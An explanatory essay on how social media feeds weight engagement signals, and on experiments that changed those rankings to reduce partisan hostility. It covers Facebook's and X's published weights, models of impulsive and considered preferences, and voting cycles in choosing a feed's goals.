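In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the change would be good for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. In their 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues call the new measure an explicit proxy for well-being, and note that nobody had published anything about its results.

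Later that year, a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave journalists a large collection of internal documents. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used them to describe the company's points system in The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a substantial comment was worth 30. The system also adjusted the points according to how the two people knew each other. Without that adjustment, and if every reply were a substantial comment, the parking complaint would score 0.93 and the holiday photo 0.40.

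Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, hostility and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. People had also adapted their posts to the new weights. A political party in Poland told the company that the change had caused its posts to go from half negative to 80 per cent negative. That is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, but parties, publishers and advertisers do study a feed's formula and write for it. Car designers mostly avoid this problem, because a cyclist does not ride differently to score well on a car's reward function.

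One of the weights was easy to improve. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (The Washington Post) that Facebook originally counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before.

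Staff also proposed to stop boosting posts that the system expected long chains of people to reshare. Facebook did this for political and health content in 2020, but according to the documents, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other content if it significantly reduced the company's measure of meaningful social interactions. The company had introduced that measure as a stand-in for well-being, and was now using it as a reason to reject a change that staff thought would make the feed healthier.

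### What Twitter and X have published

Twitter published its ranking code in March 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that no major social media platform had previously published its engagement formula. The formula's weights were not in the code, because Twitter changed them so often that it stored them separately, and it had to publish them as an extra file.

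Twitter's algorithm counted a like as half a retweet and a reply that the post's author answered as 75 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The same source puts an ordinary reply at 27 retweets, while *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* puts it at 13.5, so a reply was worth at least 27 likes by either count. Twitter updated the file soon after releasing it, which may explain the difference.

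The company, now called X, released the code for a new system in January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised to repeat this every four weeks, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports. The version that X published in May set out the formula without its weights. X added those on 13 August, according to a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, whose title means "copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like". In August a reply counted for 5 points, or ten likes. Mick, who reads each release with the help of an AI model, lists some newer weights from December:

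| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 | Weight in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Sending the post in a private message | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Liking the post | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
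| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |

Only the ratios between weights affect the order, since doubling every weight would double every score. The penalty for "not interested" grew between August and December, but the weight for a like grew faster, so "not interested" cancelled out 79 likes in December, down from 86 in August.

Changing these ratios can reorder a feed even if the predictions stay the same. Suppose a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking one post and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it, and a 5 per cent chance of liking a second post and a 2 per cent chance of replying to it. The second post ranks higher only if a reply is worth more than 15 likes. Twitter's 2023 weights would have put the second post first, and X's weights from August 2026 would put it second.

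The weight for a report multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received. After the August release, some people misread the weights of −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like as meaning that one report would wipe out 468 likes. X added a note explaining that a report is, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.005 per cent chance of reporting it, the first adds 0.025 points to the score and the second subtracts about 0.012. The weights therefore partly correct for how rare an action is, and don't directly show how much X values it.

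### Adjustments after the sum

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of X's code, describes several adjustments that X makes after calculating each post's sum. If someone has written several of the candidate posts, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third about 44 per cent, and so on down to a minimum of 25 per cent. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75 per cent. The system can also lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the 15th or 16th place, and its final selection accepts a somewhat lower total score in return for more variety.

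X also counts a predicted reply to an original post as 20 points instead of 5 if the user and the post's author follow each other. Like Facebook's change in 2018, this favours conversation between people who already know each other.

A platform also chooses whether to reward a post for holding someone's attention when they do nothing else. Narayanan noted that Twitter's 2023 formula did not appear to count how long a user would pause on a post. He approved, because people stare at things they would never choose to share. In the 2026 code, each second of predicted viewing adds 0.004 points. A predicted 30-second pause would add 0.12 points, more than the 0.10 the holiday photo would earn from X's August weights for likes and replies. But the blogger warns that the real contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions.

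These weights show what X rewards, but not which posts reach the most people. That also depends on the trained models and on how users and authors respond. Narayanan points out that Twitter could not release its trained models without violating users' privacy. In 2023 the formula multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four, but nobody outside the company could tell how many more people saw them as a result. To find out, researchers have to audit real feeds or run experiments on them.

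### Why companies use engagement

Engagement data is plentiful and arrives quickly. Suppose a company tests a new ranking on 100,000 people for a day, and each person scrolls past 200 posts. The test produces 20 million records of what people did. If the company also sends each person a one-question survey and 2 per cent reply, it gets 2,000 answers. To find out whether the new ranking makes people better informed or less lonely, it would have to wait months and separate the feed's effect from everything else in their lives.

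Engagement is also connected to revenue. If a feed shows an advert after every five posts, a user who views 60 posts a day instead of 50 sees 12 adverts instead of 10. The connection is less direct than this example suggests, though. In their 2022 paper, Stray and colleagues point out that subscription services need to keep customers for a long time, and that current recommender systems do not handle long-term outcomes well. Services funded by advertising often choose posts and adverts with separate systems that have separate objectives.

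Companies can add surveys to the formula. They ask a sample of users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict what everyone else would say, and give that prediction a weight. Suppose the model predicts a 60 per cent chance that the user will call the holiday photo worthwhile and a 40 per cent chance for the parking complaint. When a reply counts for 10 points, the complaint leads by 0.13 without the survey. The photo will rank first if the survey prediction has a weight above 0.65, because 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.13.

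Surveys can fail to represent some users, though. Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* calls for recommender systems to serve users' considered wishes. One commenter on the essay imagines a company that trains its system on the judgements of an unrepresentative group. If that group disapproves of "mindless fun", the system will learn to hide it, and people who wanted some fun after work will be worse off.

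### When more use brings less benefit

A company could make the same mistakes without being greedy, even if it cared only about its users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how, using a model of a company that wants to make its users as happy as possible but can observe only what they do.

Each user in the model has two sets of preferences. Impulsive preferences favour whatever is stimulating now. Considered preferences take into account the future and how the feed compares with whatever else the user could be doing. Posts arrive one at a time. If a post appeals to the user's impulsive preferences, the user views it, even if it conflicts with their considered ones. Otherwise, the user decides whether to carry on or leave based on their considered preferences.

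A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this matters. In the first feed, every post is worth one point less to the user than doing something else, so the user stays only on impulse. If each post has a probability p of being tempting, the user views an average of p / (1 − p) posts before reaching one that isn't. At p = 0.8 that is 4 posts, and at p = 0.9 it is 9. In the second feed, no post is tempting, but 4 posts are each worth one point more than doing something else. The user views all 4 and leaves. Engineers then find 5 more posts that are just as good.

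| | Posts viewed before the change | Posts viewed after it | Change in the user's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first feed becomes more tempting | 4 | 9 | From −4 to −9 |
| The second feed gains more good posts | 4 | 9 | From +4 to +9 |

A company that measured the average number of posts viewed would see the same success in both cases. More of this data would only make the company more certain that the average had risen from 4 to 9. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whether more engagement helps users depends on the kind of content that produced it. In their model, users who expect to lose control may also stay away altogether, so a more tempting feed can lengthen visits and still lose users.

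The model shows that incentives alone cannot explain why feeds disappoint people, but it doesn't show how much real scrolling is impulsive. Vendrov and Nixon originally listed addiction and damaged relationships among the side effects of recommender systems, but later accepted that the evidence for such harms was weak. The model treats considered preferences as what the user really wants. That seems right for someone who stays up until three watching videos and regrets it every morning, but it's less clear for someone who thinks they ought to watch lectures, never enjoys them, and has a good time watching football.

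### A Netflix engineer's objection

Vendrov and Nixon ask why recommender systems are not already aligned with their users. An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender replied in the comments, "I genuinely don't know what this means." The engineer argued that people would certainly prefer Netflix's recommendations to a random selection, so the system is already aligned in that basic sense. If critics mean something more, the engineer wrote, they need to explain how to measure it, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a change is progress.

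Another commenter doubted that users always prefer the recommendations to a random selection. This commenter had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than intended, and suggested checking, as a minimal test, whether the user is better off because the recommender exists. Others proposed asking people whether Netflix improves their lives and comparing the answers with how often autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, keeps them watching. Stray and colleagues (2021) suggest showing users a summary of the past month's recommendations, giving them time to reflect, and then asking how well it matches their goals.

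The engineer was sceptical of relying on what people say they want. Someone may ask for uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. Only a small fraction of Netflix's users rate anything, and controls often fail because nobody uses them. If Netflix recommended what people said they wanted and more of them cancelled, it would be unclear whether they had never really wanted Netflix or their stated wishes were wrong. The engineer still thought the company's incentives were sound, because Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not viewing time, and if people pay for what they want, the company should try to provide it.

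Paying for another month is probably a more considered choice than letting the next episode play, so it gives what Kleinberg and colleagues describe as the user's considered side a chance to reject the service. But renewal is a single yes-or-no decision about the whole service. If a customer watched 40 programmes last month and regretted 15, Netflix can't tell from the renewal which 15 they regretted. Some customers also renew only because they forgot to cancel. Users of a free social network don't make even this monthly decision.

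Nobody has a complete measure of how well a feed-ranking system is aligned with its users. Critics can still identify particular failures, as Facebook itself did with the angry emoji. But they can't add up all the gains and losses to show that a feed as a whole has become better for its users, so progress is harder to demonstrate than it is for a car company that can count injuries.

### What a perfect measure of users' wishes would leave out

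If someone solved the engineer's problem, a company would know exactly how much each user would value each post after careful reflection, and could rank posts by that instead of by engagement. Clickbait would disappear, along with anything else that people regret viewing. This would remove the first fault of engagement, that it's a poor proxy for what users really want.

A second problem would remain, because a feed also affects people who aren't reading it. Imagine a video of a woman slipping in a supermarket. It is real, nobody broke a law by filming it, and 10,000 people would each value it at 1 point, even on reflection. The next best post is worth 0.9 to each of them. Showing the video first gains the viewers 1,000 points in total, but humiliates a woman who may not use the service. Some people would say that anyone in a public place has to accept this risk, while others would say that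 no number of amused strangers can justify it. Even if the company could measure her distress as precisely as the viewers' enjoyment, people would still disagree about whether to subtract one from the other.

None of the 15 actions in the formula that X published in May captures her objection, because the formula predicts only what the viewer will do. Stray and colleagues' 2022 paper lists four groups with a stake in a recommender system: users, content creators, the platform and non-users, who produce no clicks for the system to learn from.

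Authors also compete for limited attention. When X lifts an unknown author's post to 15th place, some other post moves down, even if the user would have preferred it. The user may gain later, since X can't discover a good new author without showing their posts to somebody. But a company could also promote newcomers because it thinks they deserve a chance. Stray and colleagues' 2021 paper describes how Spotify faced the same question with music and defined a playlist as "fair" if it included artists at different levels of popularity. A well-known musician might think it fairer to let listeners' preferences decide.

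Removing bad content does not settle such questions either. Stray and colleagues pointed out in a 2022 paper that a rule against false information does not determine which true stories a news service should show. Suppose most people in a city would, on reflection, rather read about local burglaries than about the council's budget. A feed that showed them burglaries would serve them well as readers. But they also vote on the budget, and the result binds everyone in the city, including people who never open the app.

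## What happens when the ranking objective is changed?

Since 2020, researchers have tested how different rankings affect people on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, X and Bluesky, a smaller social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Most of the studies measured hostility between US Democrats and Republicans.

### What users thought of their own feeds

In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users for the audit in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order, noting whether each political post was hostile towards the other side, how each post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see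 posts like it.

The chronological list shows what people would see from the accounts they chose to follow. If someone follows only angry commentators, the list will be full of angry posts, and the researchers would not attribute that anger to the ranking.

The engagement-based posts expressed more hostility towards the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely values usually spread around their average. If the values follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.24 standard deviations moves the average from above 50 per cent of the original values to above 59 per cent. The posts also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 for political posts. After reading the engagement-based posts, people felt worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations.

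Overall, participants slightly preferred the posts chosen by the engagement-based ranking, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological list. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the service with the engagement-based ranking, so revealed and stated preferences conflicted for political posts.

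Milli and colleagues used the ratings to build a third list from the same pool of about 20 posts. A post scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and the ten highest-scoring posts made the list. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-based list, but almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat, for example, would see fewer posts by Republicans insulting Democrats, but about as many by Democrats insulting Republicans.

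The researchers made a small change to how ties were broken. When posts had the same score, they put those without hostility first instead of choosing at random. Ties were common because there were only three possible scores, so the change greatly reduced hostile content, without showing people more posts from their own side than the original lists did. However, the researchers chose this rule themselves, without users asking for it.

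The engagement-based ranking supplied about half the posts in the pool, so users may have had few civil posts from the other side to choose from. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit measured reactions to individual posts, and those reactions may not last.

### Changing Facebook and Instagram during an election

To find out whether a feed has lasting effects on attitudes, researchers have to change it for weeks and then survey its users. Academics and Meta researchers did this together around the 2020 American presidential election. The lead academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

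Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the normal ranking to a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the services. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Over three months, their political knowledge, political attitudes and affective polarization (the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other) did not change significantly.

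A second experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), followed 23,377 Facebook users for three months. For some of them, Facebook moved down all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. Such posts fell from about 54 to 36 per cent of what these users saw. These users also saw fewer uncivil posts and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation.

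The researchers detected no change in any of the eight attitudes they measured, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each, but it could have missed smaller ones.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that the researchers ran on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's help. They paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could test the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

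| | Stayed chronological | Turned algorithm on | Stayed on algorithm | Turned algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

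Turning the algorithm on made a statistically significant difference to all four, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 20. Turning it off made no significant difference to any of them, even though about three times as many people took part in that comparison. On an index of all the policy and current events questions, turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

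The accounts people followed may explain why the effect went only one way. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed posts from political activists 27 per cent more often and posts from news organisations 58 per cent less often. It increased conservative posts by 20 per cent and liberal posts by 3 per cent. People who turned it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, while those who turned it off kept following the accounts they already followed.

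Suppose someone follows 50 accounts, and the algorithm leads them to follow ten more, all activists who each post twice as often as the others. If this person then switches to a chronological feed, the activists will still supply 20 of every 70 posts.

People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also have reacted differently to the algorithm, perhaps because they like to control what they read. Gauthier and colleagues found that differences in characteristics such as age and education did not explain the result, but they could not rule out differences in personality. For most participants, they also had to trust the person's own report of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed.

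### Why both results can be true

The Meta experiments tested something closer to turning the algorithm off. Their participants had already been using ranked feeds, which could have influenced their opinions and the accounts they followed. Three months of a different feed might not reverse those effects, so we can learn little from the results about how ranking affected people when they first used it.

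The services also differed in how much political content they showed. Political posts made up about 7 per cent of what the median American Facebook user saw in 2020, but about half of the posts in the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X. The two studies classified posts differently, but a gap this large suggests that X had far more political posts to rank.

Turning X's algorithm on or off had no significant effect on affective polarization, and neither did the changes to Facebook and Instagram. On X, people's views on particular issues changed, but their feelings about the two parties did not.

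When Facebook changed everyone's feed in 2018, some authors adapted their posts. None of these experiments could measure such an effect. Nyhan and colleagues' experiment included about one in 10,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States in 2020, too few to give any politician or publisher a reason to write differently.

### Ranking against hostility

A chronological feed is a crude way to reduce hostility because it orders posts by time, regardless of content. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) targeted hostile posts directly in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Their ten-day experiment, published in *Science*, involved 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign.

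Participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds as they opened X. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. After three days of normal use, the extension moved flagged posts down for one group and added more for another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds the extension did not change.

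Piccardi and colleagues asked people to rate their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. After a week, people who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarization. The estimates are uncertain, and the true effect of seeing fewer flagged posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

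While scrolling, people who saw fewer flagged posts also reported less anger, by about 5 points out of 100, and less sadness. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. The ranking changes had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted posts.

The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the warmer feelings lasted. The participants all identified as Democrats or Republicans, used X on a computer, and had feeds with at least some political content, so other users might react less.

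### Five rankings over six months

A much longer trial tested several objectives at once. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) invited researchers to propose new rankings and tested three of the entries alongside two of their own. They used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people in the United States from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants included a control group with normal feeds.

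The five rankings were:

- **Constructive**, which moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Constructive, less toxic**, which did the same and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- **Surprising politics**, which replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes, such as a liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
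- **Cross-party**, which replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- **Added news**, which inserted articles from 95 reliable news organisations with a range of political leanings.

The table compares each group with the control group. The first two columns of results are in standard deviations and the last two are in minutes a day. Results in bold are statistically significant.

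| Ranking | Affective polarization | Quality of experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Constructive, less toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** |
| Surprising politics | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** |
| Cross-party | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** |
| Added news | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 |
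| All five together | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** |

Taken together, the rankings reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. If the values follow a bell curve, that moves the average person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. People's feelings towards the two parties' voters were about 40 points apart on a 100-point scale, and the gap narrowed by about 1.5 points. The evidence for this narrowing is weaker, because the data are also consistent with no change.

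Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes. If none of them had really changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one statistically significant result would still be about 40 per cent. All five estimates for polarization are in the same direction, but their agreement is limited evidence because an unusual control group would affect all of them. Piccardi and colleagues' result makes a real reduction in polarization more likely.

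The trial also helps to explain why the Meta experiments detected no effect. An effect of 0.03 is a quarter of the smallest that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. Changes this small are hard to detect even with thousands of participants, whereas Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes is obvious.

People reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankings. The survey asked whether they had made meaningful connections, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The results were worst for added news and surprising politics. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests two possible reasons: the team did not have time to test and refine the rankings with users, and news about the other side may be unpleasant to read.

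The trial found no significant change in well-being, empathy for the other party, or support for political violence. Even adding news did not improve people's knowledge of current events. Trust in other people rose slightly.

The effects on use were mixed. People in the study spent about five and a half minutes a day on their computers using Facebook and three using X. The loss of 0.37 minutes on Facebook was about 7 per cent, which a company that sells advertising would notice. The combined figure for X was a gain of about 11 per cent, but it is a poor guide to the separate rankings, whose effects have a simple average of only 0.13 minutes. Cross-party ranking reduced time on X by half a minute. Still, the gains suggest that a company would not always lose money by making its feed less hostile.

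Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a company adopts such a ranking, partly because the extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. People who become less hostile may also share fewer hostile posts with their friends, and politicians may change what they write if insults stop reaching so many readers. These predictions are reasonable, but the trial could not test them. Some members of the team are now building feeds that Bluesky users will be able to choose.

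About 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 3,739 completed the final survey. People dropped out of the treatment and control groups at similar rates, so the losses probably did not create the effects. However, those who stayed may not be typical users.

### A feed with quieter extremes

On Bluesky, researchers can write the whole ranking themselves, which avoids some of the limits of browser extensions. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a trial by William Brady and colleagues with 2,000 Democrats and Republicans. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, each participant used one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another was chronological. The third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of people who post unusually often, made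 toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely to appear.

The engagement-based feed increased posts expressing moral outrage by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with the chronological feed. Its users came to think that people in their network disliked the other party more. The researchers' own ranking showed people less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. But the researchers' ranking did not significantly change how hostile people thought others were, according to a summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the paper on the trial.

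The same summary reports that only 13.6 per cent of participants ever engaged with a toxic post, and the most active 5 per cent accounted for three quarters of that engagement. A ranking that learns from everyone's clicks and replies can therefore let a few people strongly influence what everyone else sees.

The engagement-based feed also gave people a less accurate idea of what others found acceptable, though not in the way the researchers had expected. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that people using this feed thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was. Brady suggests this was because they had seen others object to such posts.

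The trial lasted only eight weeks, and Bluesky's users lean left. As in the other trials, most people's feeds stayed the same, so the results do not show how authors would respond if the whole network adopted the new ranking.

### What would count as success?

Companies can change what a feed rewards, and researchers can measure some of the consequences, but deciding which consequences matter is a value judgement. Both Piccardi and colleagues and Stray and colleagues made such a judgement when they chose affective polarization as a main outcome.

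There is a good case for reducing partisan hostility. Stray and colleagues accept that conflict is a normal part of democracy, and want to make it constructive rather than remove it. They argue that people who are strongly hostile to the other side become less tolerant and less willing to compromise, and that this hostility can lead to violence. People can become less hostile without changing their minds about policy. Someone can want much lower taxes and still be happy to have friends who want higher ones. Both parties could therefore accept this goal more easily than, say, the goal of increasing support for a carbon tax. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects on Democrats and Republicans.

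Part of the case against ranking to reduce polarization is empirical, and better experiments could settle it. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that other scholars have found limited evidence that affective polarization leads to political violence or weakens support for democracy. Their own trial reduced polarization without significantly changing support for violence, but the reduction was so small that any resulting change would have been hard to detect.

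The experiments could not settle whether people ought to feel warmer towards the other side. Suppose a party's leaders try to overturn an election they lost. A voter who reads about it and feels colder towards the party has become more polarized, but is also better informed. A feed that hid the story would score better on polarization. A defender of the measure could reply that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge measured feelings towards the other party's voters, and that people should blame the leaders instead. But the voter may think that those who keep supporting such leaders deserve some of the blame.

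The score can also improve in ways that some people would not welcome. In the six-month trial, about half the reduction seems to have come from people feeling less warmly towards their own side. Some would call that healthy independence, but people who rely on a party to defend their rights may see it as a loss.

A feed can also have political effects that this measure misses. X's algorithm changed people's opinions about Trump and Ukraine without changing affective polarization, so a company that tracked only polarization would have concluded that its ranking was harmless. Some conservatives may see the change as a correction to biased news coverage, while some liberals may see it as manipulation, so they could disagree about whether X should fix anything even if they accepted all the study's figures.

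The Bluesky ranking favours constructive posts over toxic ones, which is a judgement about content. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the researchers made no claims about what content was good or bad, and only wanted feeds to be more representative. But making a feed representative also involves a choice. If one person posts 50 times a day and 50 people post once each, the feed can weight every post equally or every person equally.

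Accuracy and civility may also conflict. Users of the engagement-based feed overestimated how much others objected to toxic posts. If they learned that others mind less than they think, some might post more insults.

Some choices between rankings are easier. In the six-month trial, the "constructive, less toxic" ranking reduced polarization by about as much as added news did, but people's experiences did not decline significantly. The trial was too small to distinguish the rankings reliably. If a larger trial confirmed the difference, anyone who cared about hostility, users' experiences or both would prefer the "constructive, less toxic" ranking.

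Choosing between added news and the original feed is harder, because the added news slightly reduces hostility but makes the feed less pleasant. Someone who fears political violence may accept that tradeoff, while someone who opens Facebook to relax after work may not.

Even the "constructive, less toxic" ranking affects people who were not surveyed. It moves down posts that express moral outrage, which its designers define as anger, disgust or frustration at those who seem to violate the poster's ethical standards. A furious post about a landlord who left a family without heating would count. Ranking that post lower might give readers a calmer evening, but fewer of them would learn about the family.

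## Can people who disagree about feeds agree on how to decide?

A video of a police officer hitting a protester might divide the groups with a stake in a feed like this:

| Group | What it usually wants from a feed | What it might want done with the video |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Posts that are worth their time | Some want to know what the police did, and others opened the app to relax |
| Posters | An audience, and rules they can predict | The person who filmed it wants millions to see it |
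| Advertisers | Attention and sales | They don't want their adverts next to violence |
| Companies | Users who come back, revenue and few scandals | They gain clicks but may lose advertisers |
| Parents | Limits on what children see and for how long | They may hide it from a child of 9 but discuss it with one of 16 |
| Governments | Order, safety and sometimes less criticism | The police minister wants it out of sight, and the opposition wants it at the top |

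These groups are unlikely to agree on where the video should rank, but they might agree on a way to decide, as Britain did with its 14-day rule for embryo research.

### What nearly everyone wants removed

Almost nobody wants a feed full of spam, investment scams or images of child abuse. Companies try to remove this material before ranking begins, and Stray and colleagues largely leave it out of their 2022 review of values in recommender systems.

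Technical work on detecting spam and images of child abuse resembles work on driving safety. Suppose a service receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are spam. Its old filter catches 9,000 of them and wrongly removes 2,000 honest posts. A new filter catches 9,500 and wrongly removes 1,000. Users see half as much spam, half as many honest posts are removed, and only the spammers are worse off. Software can detect known images of child abuse by computing a digital fingerprint of each upload and comparing it with fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified. If engineers make the matching work on cropped copies, they help the children in the images without making the feed worse for anyone with a legitimate interest in it.

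The resemblance is imperfect because spammers study the filter and change their messages, a problem that car designers mostly avoid. A company also earns money from fraudulent adverts until it removes them. As with cars, someone has to decide how to use a better system. If the company made the new filter stricter, it might catch 9,900 spam posts but also block 5,000 honest ones. People who all hate child abuse also disagree about whether companies should scan private messages to find it.

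Agreement weakens further when a category is hard to define. For *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), two research assistants judged which of 300 YouTube videos were conspiratorial or extreme. Their agreement was 0.44 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A third person settled the differences, and the researchers then tested an AI model against the final labels. The model found 88 per cent of the problematic videos, but 38 per cent of the videos it flagged were not problematic and would be wrongly demoted if a company moved down everything the model flagged.

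### When majorities go round in a circle

One might try to settle the rest with a vote. Suppose a company asks its users whether the feed should put accuracy, civility or open reach first. Open reach means that anyone can find a large audience, whatever they say and however they say it. The users fall into three groups:

| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
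| 35% | Accuracy | Civility | Open reach |
| 33% | Civility | Open reach | Accuracy |
| 32% | Open reach | Accuracy | Civility |

The 33 per cent want less abuse but don't trust a company to judge what is true. The 32 per cent would rather have a company check facts than police people's tone.

In head-to-head votes, accuracy beats civility with 67 per cent, civility beats open reach with 68 per cent, and open reach beats accuracy with 65 per cent. Whichever goal the company picks, about two thirds of its users would prefer a particular alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the 18th century.

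The company could hold two rounds, but then whoever sets the order can choose the winner without changing anybody's mind. If the first round is between accuracy and civility, accuracy wins and then loses to open reach. If the first round is between civility and open reach, civility wins and then loses to accuracy.

A points system does produce a winner. With 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second, 100 typical users would give accuracy 102 points, civility 101 and open reach 97. Accuracy would win, although 65 of the 100 prefer open reach to it. Other methods have problems too. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, preventing one person from dictating the result, and ranking any two options using only people's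 views of those two.

Mixing the goals doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the company divides 100 points of weight among them, and each group cares only about its first choice. An equal split would lose to 50 for accuracy and 50 for civility, since two groups gain. That split would lose to 60 for accuracy and 40 for open reach, which would lose to 50 each for civility and open reach.

The example is invented, and a real survey might find no cycle. Cycles can't arise if the options lie along a single line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. How many posts in ten should be political might be a question like that, and then the middle voter's favourite would beat every other option. But that question covers only one part of what a feed does.

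### Approval from people who usually disagree

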